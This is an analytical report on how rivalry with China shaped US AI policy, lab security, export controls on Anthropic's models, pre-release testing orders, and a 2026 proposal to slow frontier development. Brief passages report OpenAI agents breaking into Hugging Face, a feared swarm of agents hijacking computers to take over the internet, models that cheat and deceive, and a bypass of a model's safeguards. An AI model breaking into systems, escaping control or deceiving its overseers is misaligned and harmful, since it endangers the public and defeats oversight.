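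The change came 15 days after R1's release, which is weak evidence that R1 caused it. Since 2022, Google had been one of four companies sharing a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $9 billion. The old pledge limited what Google could sell to the Pentagon, so removing it would have made commercial sense even without DeepSeek. Google's stated reason was national rivalry, but military sales were a likely benefit, and the blog post doesn't show how much each mattered.

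### Protection against theft

Fear of China has also led to tighter security. In July 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had sped up a security overhaul after DeepSeek released R1. The company restricted which employees could see sensitive algorithms, kept some technology on computers with no internet connection, and put fingerprint scanners on certain rooms. Most safety researchers want tighter security, because anyone who steals a model's trained parameters can remove its safeguards.

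However, the measures didn't fit the complaint very well. OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of distilling its models, and anyone with enough accounts can collect the answers needed for that through the public service. A fingerprint scanner protects against spies and disloyal employees, who were already a risk before R1, but it doesn't stop people from collecting answers this way.

Anthropic's policy links security to rivalry more generally. It recommends that labs with models that can automate AI research defend themselves against the strongest attackers "not bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime." States that joined such a regime would no longer have to count as threats to each other's models. The recommendation names no country, but by this logic labs could spend less on the necessary security if an agreement included China. Anthropic had launched ambitious security research projects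 by April 2026.

In May 2025, four months after DeepSeek released R1, Anthropic narrowed its security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, including employees working for a foreign state. Anthropic said that the main danger from its models at the time was misuse by many people, and that the few employees able to steal a model hardly affected that risk. A company worried mainly about Chinese spies would probably not have made that change.

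### The campaign for American open models

Competition from China is most direct in open-weight models, because American frontier labs keep their best models closed. In August 2025 Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, launched the ATOM Project, short for American Truly Open Models. He argued that researchers and startups build on whatever good models they can download, and that these were increasingly Chinese. The project called for American labs devoted to open models, with at least 10,000 advanced chips.

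The campaign's main evidence is that total downloads of Chinese open models overtook those of American ones in 2025. Downloads are an imperfect measure of use, since one company's automated system can download the same model thousands of times, and a small model's popularity may be weak evidence about the frontier. But Raschka's lags support the same conclusion, with Amazon's Ergo nearly twice as far behind the frontier as Kimi K3.1 Pro. American companies could reasonably conclude from this that they were losing the market for open models, without relying on any theory about who would reach AGI.

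Funding for open models followed, though the campaign can't have caused all of it. Ten days after the campaign launched, the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia announced $152 million for open models at Lambert's institute, which they must have planned well before. In October 2025 the startup Reflection AI raised $2 billion to build American open models, and its chief executive called DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen a wake-up call.

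Open weights could help or harm safety. They let university researchers study a model in ways a closed service doesn't allow. But they can't be recalled once released, so an American equivalent of GLM-5.3 would be as useful to hackers as the Chinese original. Supporters can answer that the Chinese models are available anyway, which is the same reasoning as in OpenAI's competitor clause. That argument holds only if the American model is no stronger than the Chinese ones.

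### Working hours

The evidence on working hours is mostly anecdotal. Some American AI startups have copied "996," the Chinese technology industry's schedule of 9 a.m. to 9 p.m., six days a week, which China's top court declared illegal in 2021. In September 2025, Eric Schmidt told an audience that Americans would have to accept trade-offs because they were competing with people in China who worked these hours. Schmidt was then running a rocket maker, Relativity Space, rather than an AI lab.

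Employers that ask for long hours usually have closer competitors in mind than Chinese AI labs. Rilla, which sells software for coaching salespeople and was not competing with DeepSeek to build AGI, warned applicants to expect about 70 hours a week. In a February 2025 memo, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin told staff working on its Gemini models that 60 hours a week was the "sweet spot" for productivity and that "the final race to A.G.I. is afoot." The memo, as *The New York Times* reported it, was about competition in general, and Google's main rivals in that race were OpenAI and Anthropic.

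Ramp, a corporate card company, found that businesses in San Francisco spent more on Saturday meals in 2025 than in previous years. This suggests more weekend work, but the spending data don't show whether the people eating were building AI, why they were in the office, or how the extra hours affected safety. Longer hours may cause tired engineers to miss warning signs, but they may also give teams time to finish tests they would otherwise have dropped.

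### American rivals and Chinese rivals

Most of these records fit Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's point that the race to AGI is between American companies. The *Financial Times* named American rivals when it reported shorter tests at OpenAI, and Anthropic's argument for revising its policy doesn't depend on any competitor being Chinese. The money is mostly American too. Transformer notes that Zhipu had raised around $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Investors also put pressure on companies, wherever their competitors are based. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic signed computing deals worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, and a company with such commitments needs revenue soon.

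His point fits less well where Chinese companies offer something that American labs don't, such as open-weight models or low prices. It also doesn't account for security, where the worry is state espionage. When a company's document mentions only "competitors", the company may still mean Chinese ones. Companies have much more reason to name a country when they lobby in Washington than when they write a safety policy.

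China may matter most as a limit on how far American labs would slow down together. When several lab leaders called for a slower pace in September 2026, Dario Amodei wrote that a perceived need to stay ahead of China restricted how much democracies could do, as Rosenbacke and colleagues report. Suppose the leading lab is three weeks ahead of the next American lab and 13 weeks ahead of the best Chinese one. It can delay a release by about three weeks on its own before it loses first place, but the American labs can wait 13 weeks if they all wait together. If they all wrongly believed the Chinese lab was only six weeks behind, a lab acting alone could still wait three weeks, but the group would give up seven weeks that it could have spent on safety.

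## Government records: deregulation, chip controls and testing

The Biden and Trump administrations both wanted to keep the United States ahead of China in AI, but they drew opposite conclusions about chips and safety rules. Biden's officials restricted chip exports, while Trump's allowed some sales and removed rules for American labs. In 2026, Trump's officials began to influence when those labs could release their strongest models.

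### Two ideas of winning

People disagree about chips largely because they define winning differently. Transformer describes three beliefs that became popular in Washington under Biden: AGI was near, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever had it first would gain lasting dominance. If all three are true, any chip sold to China might help it win, and slowing China down is worth losing a lot of business.

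Several of Trump's advisers reject the idea that AGI is imminent. Sriram Krishnan, who advised the White House on AI, called it "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong." If AGI is not imminent, the contest with China looks more like one for market share. David Sacks said that winning means "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's." That stack includes chips and software as well as models, and in Fox Business' *China closes gap in AI model development*, Sacks described models as just the surface of the competition.

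| | Reach AGI first | Have the world run on American technology |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters | Biden's technology advisers, Anthropic | Sacks, Nvidia |
| Effect of selling chips to China | Brings China closer to AGI | Keeps Chinese labs dependent on American suppliers |
| What would undermine the theory | AGI is far off, or coming second costs little | China develops its own chips anyway |

Engineers on Zhihu noted that DeepSeek still relied on Nvidia's software, which is some evidence that China depends on American technology. But Beijing has been pushing its labs to buy Chinese chips, which suggests that it will not accept this dependence for long. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a blog post that sides with AI safety campaigners, argues that China would use American chips while developing its own.

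The post cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, of how much computing power the United States and China would each add in 2026. The United States would add 31 times as much as China if nobody smuggled chips, and ten times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate. If Washington also allowed sales of an advanced chip then under discussion, the ratio would fall to about two. Trump later approved sales of a different chip, the H200, so the last figure doesn't measure the effect of his decision.

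Astral Codex Ten accuses Sacks of inconsistency for opposing safety rules because of China while supporting chip sales to China. The two positions are consistent under Sacks' theory, because both help American companies sell more. But someone who accepts a smaller lead in computing power to increase sales can't reject safety testing merely because it would shrink the lead slightly.

### Fewer rules for American labs

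Biden's 2023 order, which Trump revoked on his first day back in office, contained only two main sets of requirements for AI and cloud companies, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank critical of Trump. If that is right, revoking the order can't have freed much of the labs' time.

Trump's allies next tried to block state AI laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which supporters said the country needed to beat China, but the ban did not become law. In December Trump signed an order against state AI laws, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). Its opening sentence links American leadership in AI to "dominance across many domains." The law firm Pillsbury reports that the Justice Department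 later joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination. California and New York still passed laws on frontier models.

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls the reasoning behind such measures the "Regulation Sacrifice." It holds that an extra month of speed does more for national security than any reduction in risk from oversight. Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, argues that this makes sense only on three assumptions:

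1. Dropping rules produces a lasting lead.
2. Rules slow innovation down a lot.
3. The extra speed makes the country safer overall.

Abiri rejects all three. Against the first, he points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. But a shrinking score gap doesn't necessarily mean a shrinking lag, and a supporter of speed could reply that a short lead needs more protection than a long one. Abiri's stronger point is that rivals soon get the same abilities, so the country gives up a lasting protection for a temporary gain.

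On the third assumption, Abiri argues that dropping safeguards makes dangerous models easier for hostile governments and criminals to use. He also expects each country's deregulation to encourage the other's. Transformer reports that Samm Sacks of New America was at a conference in Shanghai in 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan, whose first line describes a race for "global dominance." A Chinese participant said this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. The remark suggests a plausible way for one country's deregulation to encourage the other's, but it doesn't show that Beijing changed any policy.

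### The order that Trump postponed

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. According to the legal news site Mondaq, Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber changed the administration's mind about working with labs on new models before release. Officials drafted an order asking labs to let the government examine such models before releasing them, and Trump planned to sign it on May 21.

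Hours before the ceremony, he called it off. "We're leading China," he told reporters, adding that he didn't want anything to "get in the way of that lead." But Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) quotes people who said that several technology executives could not attend. Other reports, which PYMNTS summarizes, named Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg among those who had questioned the draft. The lobbying firm BGR (2026) mentions reports that Sacks, who had left the White House by then, had raised concerns. More than one of these explanations could be true, since an executive who disliked the draft for commercial reasons could have used China to argue against it.

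Trump signed a revised order on June 2. It allows the government up to 30 days with a model, down from 90 in the draft. Some industry officials had wanted 14. BGR found the two versions otherwise substantially the same. Its managing director Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, wrote that Sacks may have won the battle over the delay but "lost the war."

Under the order, government agencies use a classified process to decide which models have hacking abilities advanced enough to count as "covered," and the director of the National Security Agency makes the final decision. A developer can then volunteer to give the government early access. This 30-day period comes before the developer shares the model with other "trusted partners," such as companies that protect critical infrastructure, so the public may wait longer than 30 days for the model. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive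 Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) calls the order the administration's most significant step toward federal oversight of AI.

Trump's belief about the lead was accurate, as CAISI had that same month put DeepSeek's best model about eight months behind. It was also relevant, because a long wait before release could reduce the public lead. But the United States was no further ahead on June 2 than on May 21, so either the shorter wait satisfied Trump or China had never been the main obstacle. The public record supports the conclusion that the comparison helped delay the order by 12 days and may have helped cut the waiting period by two-thirds.

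### Export controls on Anthropic's models

On June 12, ten days after the voluntary order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get a license before any foreign national used Mythos 5 or Fable 5, the public version it had released three days earlier. The rule applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had to turn off both models for all customers to comply.

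Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. That risk is a reason to release models later or to fewer people, whereas Trump's concern in May, that China might overtake American labs, is a reason to release them sooner.

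The license requirement went well beyond that worry. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that one of Lutnick's two legal grounds covers military intelligence in particular countries, but he applied the requirement to every foreigner in the world, which was unprecedented. The Commerce Department had also advised companies since 2009 that using software remotely doesn't count as exporting it. A customer with employees in Canada sued.

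It's also doubtful that withdrawing Fable 5 kept much from Chinese spies. The government acted after learning of a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and said it had exposed only minor flaws, which other public models, including GPT-5.5, could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported the company in an open letter. Rep. Liccardo's office (2026) wrote to the Commerce Department to ask for the factual basis of the supposed military intelligence risk.

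Hostility toward Anthropic may also have played a part. Earlier in the year, the administration had put the company on a national security blacklist after Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Center for American Progress thinks the administration has given little reason to trust its motives, but concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Nobody outside the government can tell how much fear of China, concern about the safeguards, and the earlier dispute each contributed to the decision.

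On June 26 Lutnick let selected partners and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. The Commerce Department ended the restrictions on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert's *United States government adopted export control directive*.

### Oversight without published rules

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-5.6 publicly on June 26. The government asked it to give the model only to a small group of partners first. OpenAI agreed voluntarily, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The government approved a broad release on July 8. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that it did not think this kind of access process should become "the long-term default."

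The June order explicitly rules out using it to create mandatory licenses. The Center for American Progress argues that the administration has created a licensing system anyway, because companies now expect trouble if they release a model without approval. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes a series of interventions, made without clear rules, in individual companies.

The administration finished the details of its voluntary framework in early August, as CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported, but kept them secret. They were still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered and who was allowed to read it. The requirements of Biden's order are public, in the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

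Rivalry with China probably weakened the May draft, but in June it gave the government a legal argument for a much stronger measure. The longer-lasting change was the shift from published requirements to decisions about individual models. China was only one cause of that shift, since the models' new hacking abilities had already persuaded officials to act.

Critics of the new system also cite China. RANE, a risk analysis company, warns that limits on releases could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models abroad. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, is more concerned that the United States will copy China than that it will lose to it. It argues that a White House that vets models before release can demand concessions from the labs, including limits on speech, as Beijing does.

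### The delay in Europe

The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, and the rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to postpone these rules by up to 16 months. The rules for general-purpose models, which cover frontier labs, took effect in August 2025.

The Commission's main reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies needed to comply were late and some countries had not yet appointed the authorities that would enforce the rules. A European government could accept that reason without having any view on Chinese AI.

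The Commission also had the much broader aim of making European companies more competitive. Abiri cites the Commission's April 2025 plan to make Europe a global leader in AI. That aim doesn't single out China, because leading the world would also mean overtaking the United States.

The most visible foreign pressure on Europe came from Americans, and competition with China was at most a background reason for the delay. Altman said in 2023 that OpenAI might leave the EU if it couldn't comply with its rules. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vance warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry," and Abiri cites research on American efforts to get allies to deregulate. China was part of the American argument, since Vance also mentioned authoritarian governments that steal AI and use it for surveillance. European officials may also have worried about China in private.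 Still, the case offers little support for the idea that fear of China is what weakens AI law in Europe.

### What safety rules cost

Judging whether safety rules threaten the American lead requires an estimate of their cost. Astral Codex Ten gives a rough estimate for laws like California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which mostly require the largest companies to publish their safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test models for catastrophic abilities, and report dangerous results.

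The estimate starts from two nonprofits, METR and Apollo Research, that carry out such tests on annual budgets of about $5 million and $15 million. The post allows $25 million for a large lab to do the same work and assumes that training a model like GPT-6 costs $25 billion to $75 billion, so testing would add a thousandth or less to the training cost. People at AI labs consulted for the post said that staff, complexity and delay would matter more than the tests, and suggested a total of 1%. Outside audits and devices to verify the location of chips might add another 1%.

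The post also estimates that America has ten times China's computing power and that this is worth a lead of one to two years. A percentage cost can be converted into time if each equal multiplication of computing power buys the same amount of lead:

lead lost = current lead × log(1 + extra cost) ÷ log(10)

| Extra training cost | What it might represent | Lead lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Tests for catastrophic abilities alone | 4–8 hours |
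| 1% | Current laws, including staff and delay | 2–3 days |
| 2% | The same, plus audits and chip location checks | 3–6 days |
| 20% | Monitoring like that OpenAI added in 2026 | 4–8 weeks |
| 100% | Ten future rules that cost 10% each | 4–7 months |

Even if the 1% estimate for current laws is several times too low, the loss is small compared with published lags of three to nine months. But the low figures are for reporting and testing, which take fairly little work. OpenAI's monitoring after the Hugging Face break-in was more demanding. No law required it, but a law requiring similar protections could shorten the lead by more than a month. Ten separate rules that each caused a 10% loss could eliminate most of the lead.

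Some rules might also protect the lead. SB 53 makes large labs report how they protect unreleased models from theft, and checks on the location of chips would make smuggling harder. Abiri argues that good regulation often speeds up innovation. He cites companies that say clear procedures streamline their work, and a review of environmental regulation that found generally small effects on competitiveness. Evidence from cars and factories is only suggestive for AI, where a few months matter much more, but it contradicts the assumption that regulation always makes a country lose its lead.

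### Why a 30-day wait need not delay research

A waiting period delays the release of a finished model. Suppose a lab finishes training a model on March 1, gives the government access for 30 days, and releases it on March 31. Its researchers can start using the model and training the next one on March 1. If that training takes six months, the next model will be ready on September 1 with or without the waiting period.

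Customers get each model a month later, so the lead over China in released models shrinks by one month in total. The lead in what labs can build stays the same. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) advises developers to account for the 30 days when planning product releases. The delay may be shorter than 30 days if the government tests a model while the lab is still running its own tests.

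Delaying a model's release also delays Chinese labs that distill American models. But a delay can still slow American research indirectly, because labs use customers' money to buy chips and customers' complaints to improve models, and a smaller company may need the revenue from one model to train the next. The June 12 controls did more harm to research than the voluntary delay, because they barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using the company's own models. Those employees regained access to Mythos 5 after 14 days.

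Trump's objection was much stronger against the 90-day wait in the May draft than against the 30-day wait in the order he signed. The order covers models with advanced hacking abilities. In October 2026, Epoch AI put the lag of open-weight models in this field at six to seven months. A 30-day wait takes up about 15% of that lead, and a 90-day wait would have taken up nearly half. On Raschka's general measure, the public lead was 93 days, so a 90-day wait would have taken up almost all of it.

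### How China progressed under strict rules

Matt Sheehan studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. In *Trump’s AI Order Won’t Stymie U.S. Competition with China* (2026), he uses China's own record to test whether regulation slows AI progress. He points out that China has had the world's most burdensome AI rules for four years and largely caught up with the United States during that time.

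China first regulated recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Its 2023 regulation on generative AI made companies register public models and test them before release. They had to ask a model thousands of questions on sensitive subjects, such as subversion or age discrimination, and get acceptable answers to at least 90%. They also had to screen their training data.

At first, the rules made some companies wait several months for approval and led others to give up on generative AI and turn to industrial uses. Yet Chinese labs went on to produce models that competed with American ones. Sheehan thinks researchers, capital and computing power had far more influence than regulation. He also thinks China's method helped, because officials issued narrow rules quickly, revised them often, and learned about the technology from regular meetings with companies.

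Epoch AI found an average lag of seven months, so "largely caught up" is too strong. But Sheehan's argument holds even if China hasn't caught up, because a constant lag would still mean that Chinese labs were progressing as fast as American ones while following stricter rules. The rules applied to public release, so a company could continue its research while waiting for approval.

China's record disproves the claim that a country with mandatory testing before release must fall out of the competition. Sheehan says that regulation did not cause China's progress. The record also doesn't show that the rules were harmless, because nobody knows how fast Chinese labs would have moved without them, and the companies that gave up might have included another DeepSeek. Since the tests were mainly about censorship, they are little guide to how burdensome it would be to check whether a model can hack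 a power grid.

### State laws, small developers and future rules

Some opponents of AI regulation worry more about having many different rules than about any single one. Maginnis (2025), writing for Fox News, argued that a growing maze of state laws threatens to slow American innovation while the Chinese government spends heavily on AI. The California and New York laws, however, cover much the same subjects, and a lab can use most of the same tests for both. Incompatible rules in all 50 states would be a serious burden. Going by the cost estimates above, if one set of safety rules costs a lab 1%, 50 such sets could cost it 50%, or roughly two to four months of the lead.

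Pillsbury describes a bipartisan draft bill from June 2026 that would set federal AI rules and temporarily override some state laws. A national standard like this would solve the problem Maginnis complains about without ending oversight, so it is better than banning state laws and putting nothing in their place.

Other state laws mainly affect the people who use AI. Colorado's 2024 law requires institutions that use AI for important decisions to assess it for discrimination every year, tell the people affected, and let them appeal. Astral Codex Ten argues that this could discourage schools, hospitals and small businesses from using AI, and that it threatens American competitiveness more than safety testing does. China's AI+ Initiative promotes this kind of everyday use. People who define winning as wide adoption, as Sacks does, therefore have more reason to oppose Colorado's law than bioweapons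 testing. The law also protects people from unfair decisions, and the value of that protection doesn't depend on what China does.

Small developers have a stronger complaint about testing costs. A $25 million testing program would add only 0.1% to the cost of a $25 billion training run, but it is more than four times what DeepSeek reported for training V3. An American startup building open-weight models on a similar budget could not afford it. The California and New York laws largely avoid this problem by applying to the biggest companies, but the secret federal framework may not. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the big companies have read the framework, while the administration largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A startup can't prepare for tests it isn't allowed to see, so the framework could weaken the American open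 models that people want as an alternative to Chinese ones.

The burden of future rules is harder to judge. BGR reports that the industry fears voluntary testing will become mandatory, and Skadden thinks the June order could become a basis for more substantial oversight. The action against Anthropic ten days later made that fear reasonable. Astral Codex Ten accepts that stricter rules might seriously slow American labs, perhaps in the 2030s, when China may have solved its chip shortage. But it argues that modest rules now could prevent harsher ones later, because governments tend to overreact after a disaster.

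People fear future rules mostly because they don't know what the government will demand next. A law could reduce that fear by setting the tests and the maximum wait in advance. Anthropic and the Center for American Progress have both asked for a process set by law that would still let the government block a dangerous model but require it to follow published rules.

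## The September 2026 proposal to slow AI development

In September 2026 Dario Amodei called for every frontier lab to slow its pace of development, which could use up more of the American lead over China than any testing law. He thought the size of that lead limited how far the labs could slow down. Within two days, President Trump cited the lead as a reason to refuse, and Chinese state media cited it as proof that the proposal's real target was China.

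### The week of September 8

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, after three years of research on pretraining (the first stage of building a model) there and at OpenAI. Coxon wrote on X that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." The post, reproduced in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026), drew 172 million views. In it, Coxon blames two American companies and does not mention China. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that people there did believe AI could kill everyone. He put the chance at more than 10% within a decade.

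Washington's position on China was already clear. In June Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, 2026). Bessent also said, at an event that Breitbart reported on the day Coxon resigned, that "nothing else would matter" if China pulled away (ChinaTechNews, *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). Two days later Trump dismissed fears of extinction outright.

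Amodei published his essay at 10 a.m. Eastern time on Saturday, September 12. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour later, and Sam Altman agreed at 12:30. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that evening that the direction was correct. Mok found the replies so quick that they "almost seem coordinated." He thought they were influenced by money and politics as well as sincere worry.

Trump answered on Sunday that the United States was leading China, that he wanted to keep it that way, and that "whoever wins with AI wins." *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he conceded guardrails were possible but said "negative forces" were "bringing up things that won't happen."

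Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said the same day that Congress would not lead on regulating AI safety. He accepted the need for guardrails but warned that losing the edge over China would be a "national security threat," according to Chen (2026), in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*. On Tuesday he said that a moratorium would give up that edge and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Bessent wanted labs held accountable for what they build but also said staying ahead was important. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, cites Reuters for both statements.

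### What Amodei proposed

Johnson was rejecting a moratorium that Amodei had not proposed. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress." He wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had. He set out three steps:

1. Each frontier lab gives a team of outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
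2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, "to the extent this is possible," and take the difficulty of verification seriously.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and Altman said OpenAI would match it. The second step needs government help, because competitors who agree to slow down may be breaking antitrust law. It also requires deciding what to limit. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) points out that a limit on pace could apply to what models can do, to computing power, or to how a lab splits its resources between serving customers and building new systems. Each of these limits would affect different labs.

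Amodei gave two reasons for acting now. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the whole internet through a network of hijacked computers.

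He said he had not supported a pause in 2023 because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous AI from them, so there was little to do with extra time. Current models cheat and deceive, and researchers can study how. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk.

In January, Amodei had considered slowing down essentially impossible because autocracies would carry on if democracies slowed, as Puel (2026) notes in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*. He changed his mind for two reasons, neither of them about China. He still expected Chinese labs to carry on, but he now thought the danger at home was large enough to justify using some of the lead over them to slow down.

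### How much time the lead could buy

Amodei wrote that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. Bauschard (2026) quotes his reasons in *The Race to What?*. Amodei argued that Chinese projects would run the risks of misaligned AI "that US companies are carefully preventing," and could dominate democracies militarily if they avoided those risks. He also wrote that he agreed with Bessent about the danger of a Chinese lead.

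A simple model shows how tight this limit is. Let s be the pace of American labs after they slow down and c the pace of Chinese labs, both as a share of the current pace at the frontier. If c is greater than s, China eventually catches up. The delay that American labs can gain before then is:

time gained = lead × (1 − s) ÷ (c − s)

If American labs go at half speed, s is 0.5, and the time gained in months is:

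| American lead | Chinese labs slow to 0.75 | Chinese labs keep pace at 1 | Chinese labs speed up to 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 6 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 6 months | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| 9 months | 18 | 9 | 4.5 |

Published estimates of the lead over Chinese labs in late 2026 ran from three to nine months. If Chinese labs kept their pace, a slowdown could last at most that long before it used up the whole lead, which is less than the year or two that Amodei wanted. The lead would run out even sooner if they also learned to use AI to build better AI.

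Amodei could get more time only if China slowed down too, either by agreement or because it had fewer chips. His essay asked for both. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he wanted Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and chip-making equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centers abroad. He also wanted action against distillation of American models. He predicted that these measures could "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years," as quoted in Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026).

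The controls might help too late for his plan. He expected their benefits to come over three to five years, but thought a dangerous swarm might be possible within one. Labs that wanted to slow down before those benefits came would have to rely mostly on the lead they already had.

The model may be too pessimistic, because Chinese labs would have less to copy if American labs slowed down. Their progress might then slow too, though nobody has measured by how much.

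### Three uses of the same lead

Amodei, Trump and Chinese state media all accepted that the United States was ahead:

| Who | What the lead meant | Would a larger lead change the conclusion? |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Time that labs could spend on safety | Yes, labs could slow down more |
| Trump | An advantage to keep | Nothing he said suggests so |
| Chinese state media | What the slowdown was meant to protect | Nothing they wrote suggests so |

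Trump's position is consistent if the dangers are imaginary, because slowing down would then give up part of the lead over China for no benefit. But he would presumably have refused with a smaller lead too, since falling behind would have been an even better reason to hurry. His argument leads to the same answer whether the lead is two weeks or two years, so a better estimate of the lead would probably not have changed his decision.

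Johnson may be right that a moratorium would make the United States lose its lead to China, but nobody in the exchange had asked for one. The fear of losing to China was relevant to Amodei's second step. It has little bearing on his first, because evaluators who work inside a lab while it trains its models need not delay it much.

Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied on September 14 that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global governance of AI. BNN Bloomberg's *China bristles at Anthropic CEO’s ‘fearmongering’ about its AI development* (2026) presents his remarks mainly as an objection to curbs on China's abilities. The state-backed *Global Times* went further, calling the essay a "Cold War playbook" (The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026)).

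State media had some evidence for this. Amodei said openly that he wanted to slow China's progress and widen the American lead. Xiang Ligang, a telecommunications analyst, told Global Times that it was contradictory to ask China for cooperation while restricting its access to chips. Amodei could answer that a country negotiates better from strength, but Beijing has little reason to accept a slower pace that would leave it permanently behind.

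The containment theory doesn't explain the first step, which put outsiders inside an American company and did nothing to China. By September 16 the newspaper's experts were also arguing that both slowing down and refusing to slow down served containment. On that reasoning, neither choice is evidence of a containment motive.

At least one Chinese engineer reasons about the race much as Americans do. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote in a blog post on September 13 that slacking off would be pointless because other companies would develop their models anyway. Liu also wrote that Anthropic should not control the most advanced AI (translated in Zhang 2026, *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*), a fear close to Amodei's fear of the Communist Party.

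Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks what exactly the United States is leading in, since a better model can't produce drones without factories, minerals and engineers. Bauschard also cites a 2025 warning that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan before their advantage became permanent. A wider lead could therefore make war more likely.

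Bauschard also accuses Amodei of assuming that AI might escape American control but would obey China. That is not quite fair, because Amodei thought Chinese projects also risked losing control of AI, and treated military domination as the outcome if they kept it. His claim that American companies were "carefully preventing" such risks is more open to objection, because his essay was prompted partly by an American company's agents attacking Hugging Face.

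European commentators disagreed as well. Puel wrote in the Paris journal *Le Grand Continent* that no lab had previously committed to acting alone in this way, but that Anthropic's measures were modest. Leavy (2026) sided with Trump in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, published in the British magazine *UnHerd*. Both judged the plan partly by its effect on the rivalry between the United States and China. A European government might weigh that effect differently, because a slowdown would use up a lead held by American companies.

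### Whether Washington would have agreed without China

Most of Trump's reasons for refusing to slow AI development had nothing to do with China. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, reports that Trump called the warnings "a hoax" and said robots would not take over the world. Trump wrote that the only safeguard the country needed was a strong and smart president. He also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for rules that could bankrupt them. Someone who believes this would refuse to slow AI down even if China had no AI industry.

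Ideology and financial interest both favor faster AI development. Trump had preferred light regulation since his first day back in office. He sees AI as supercharging the economy, Garekar writes. Trump made the "hoax" remark in a phone call to Jensen Huang, who was on stage at a conference. Huang thinks the risks of AI are overblown, and his company, Nvidia, sells more chips when labs build faster.

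Distrust of the companies was another obstacle. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, suspected Amodei of seeking "regulatory capture," meaning rules that protect established companies from new competitors. He also thought the labs feared lawsuits over damaging cyberattacks. He wrote that if their models were frightening, the labs could slow down on their own, and told them to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission."

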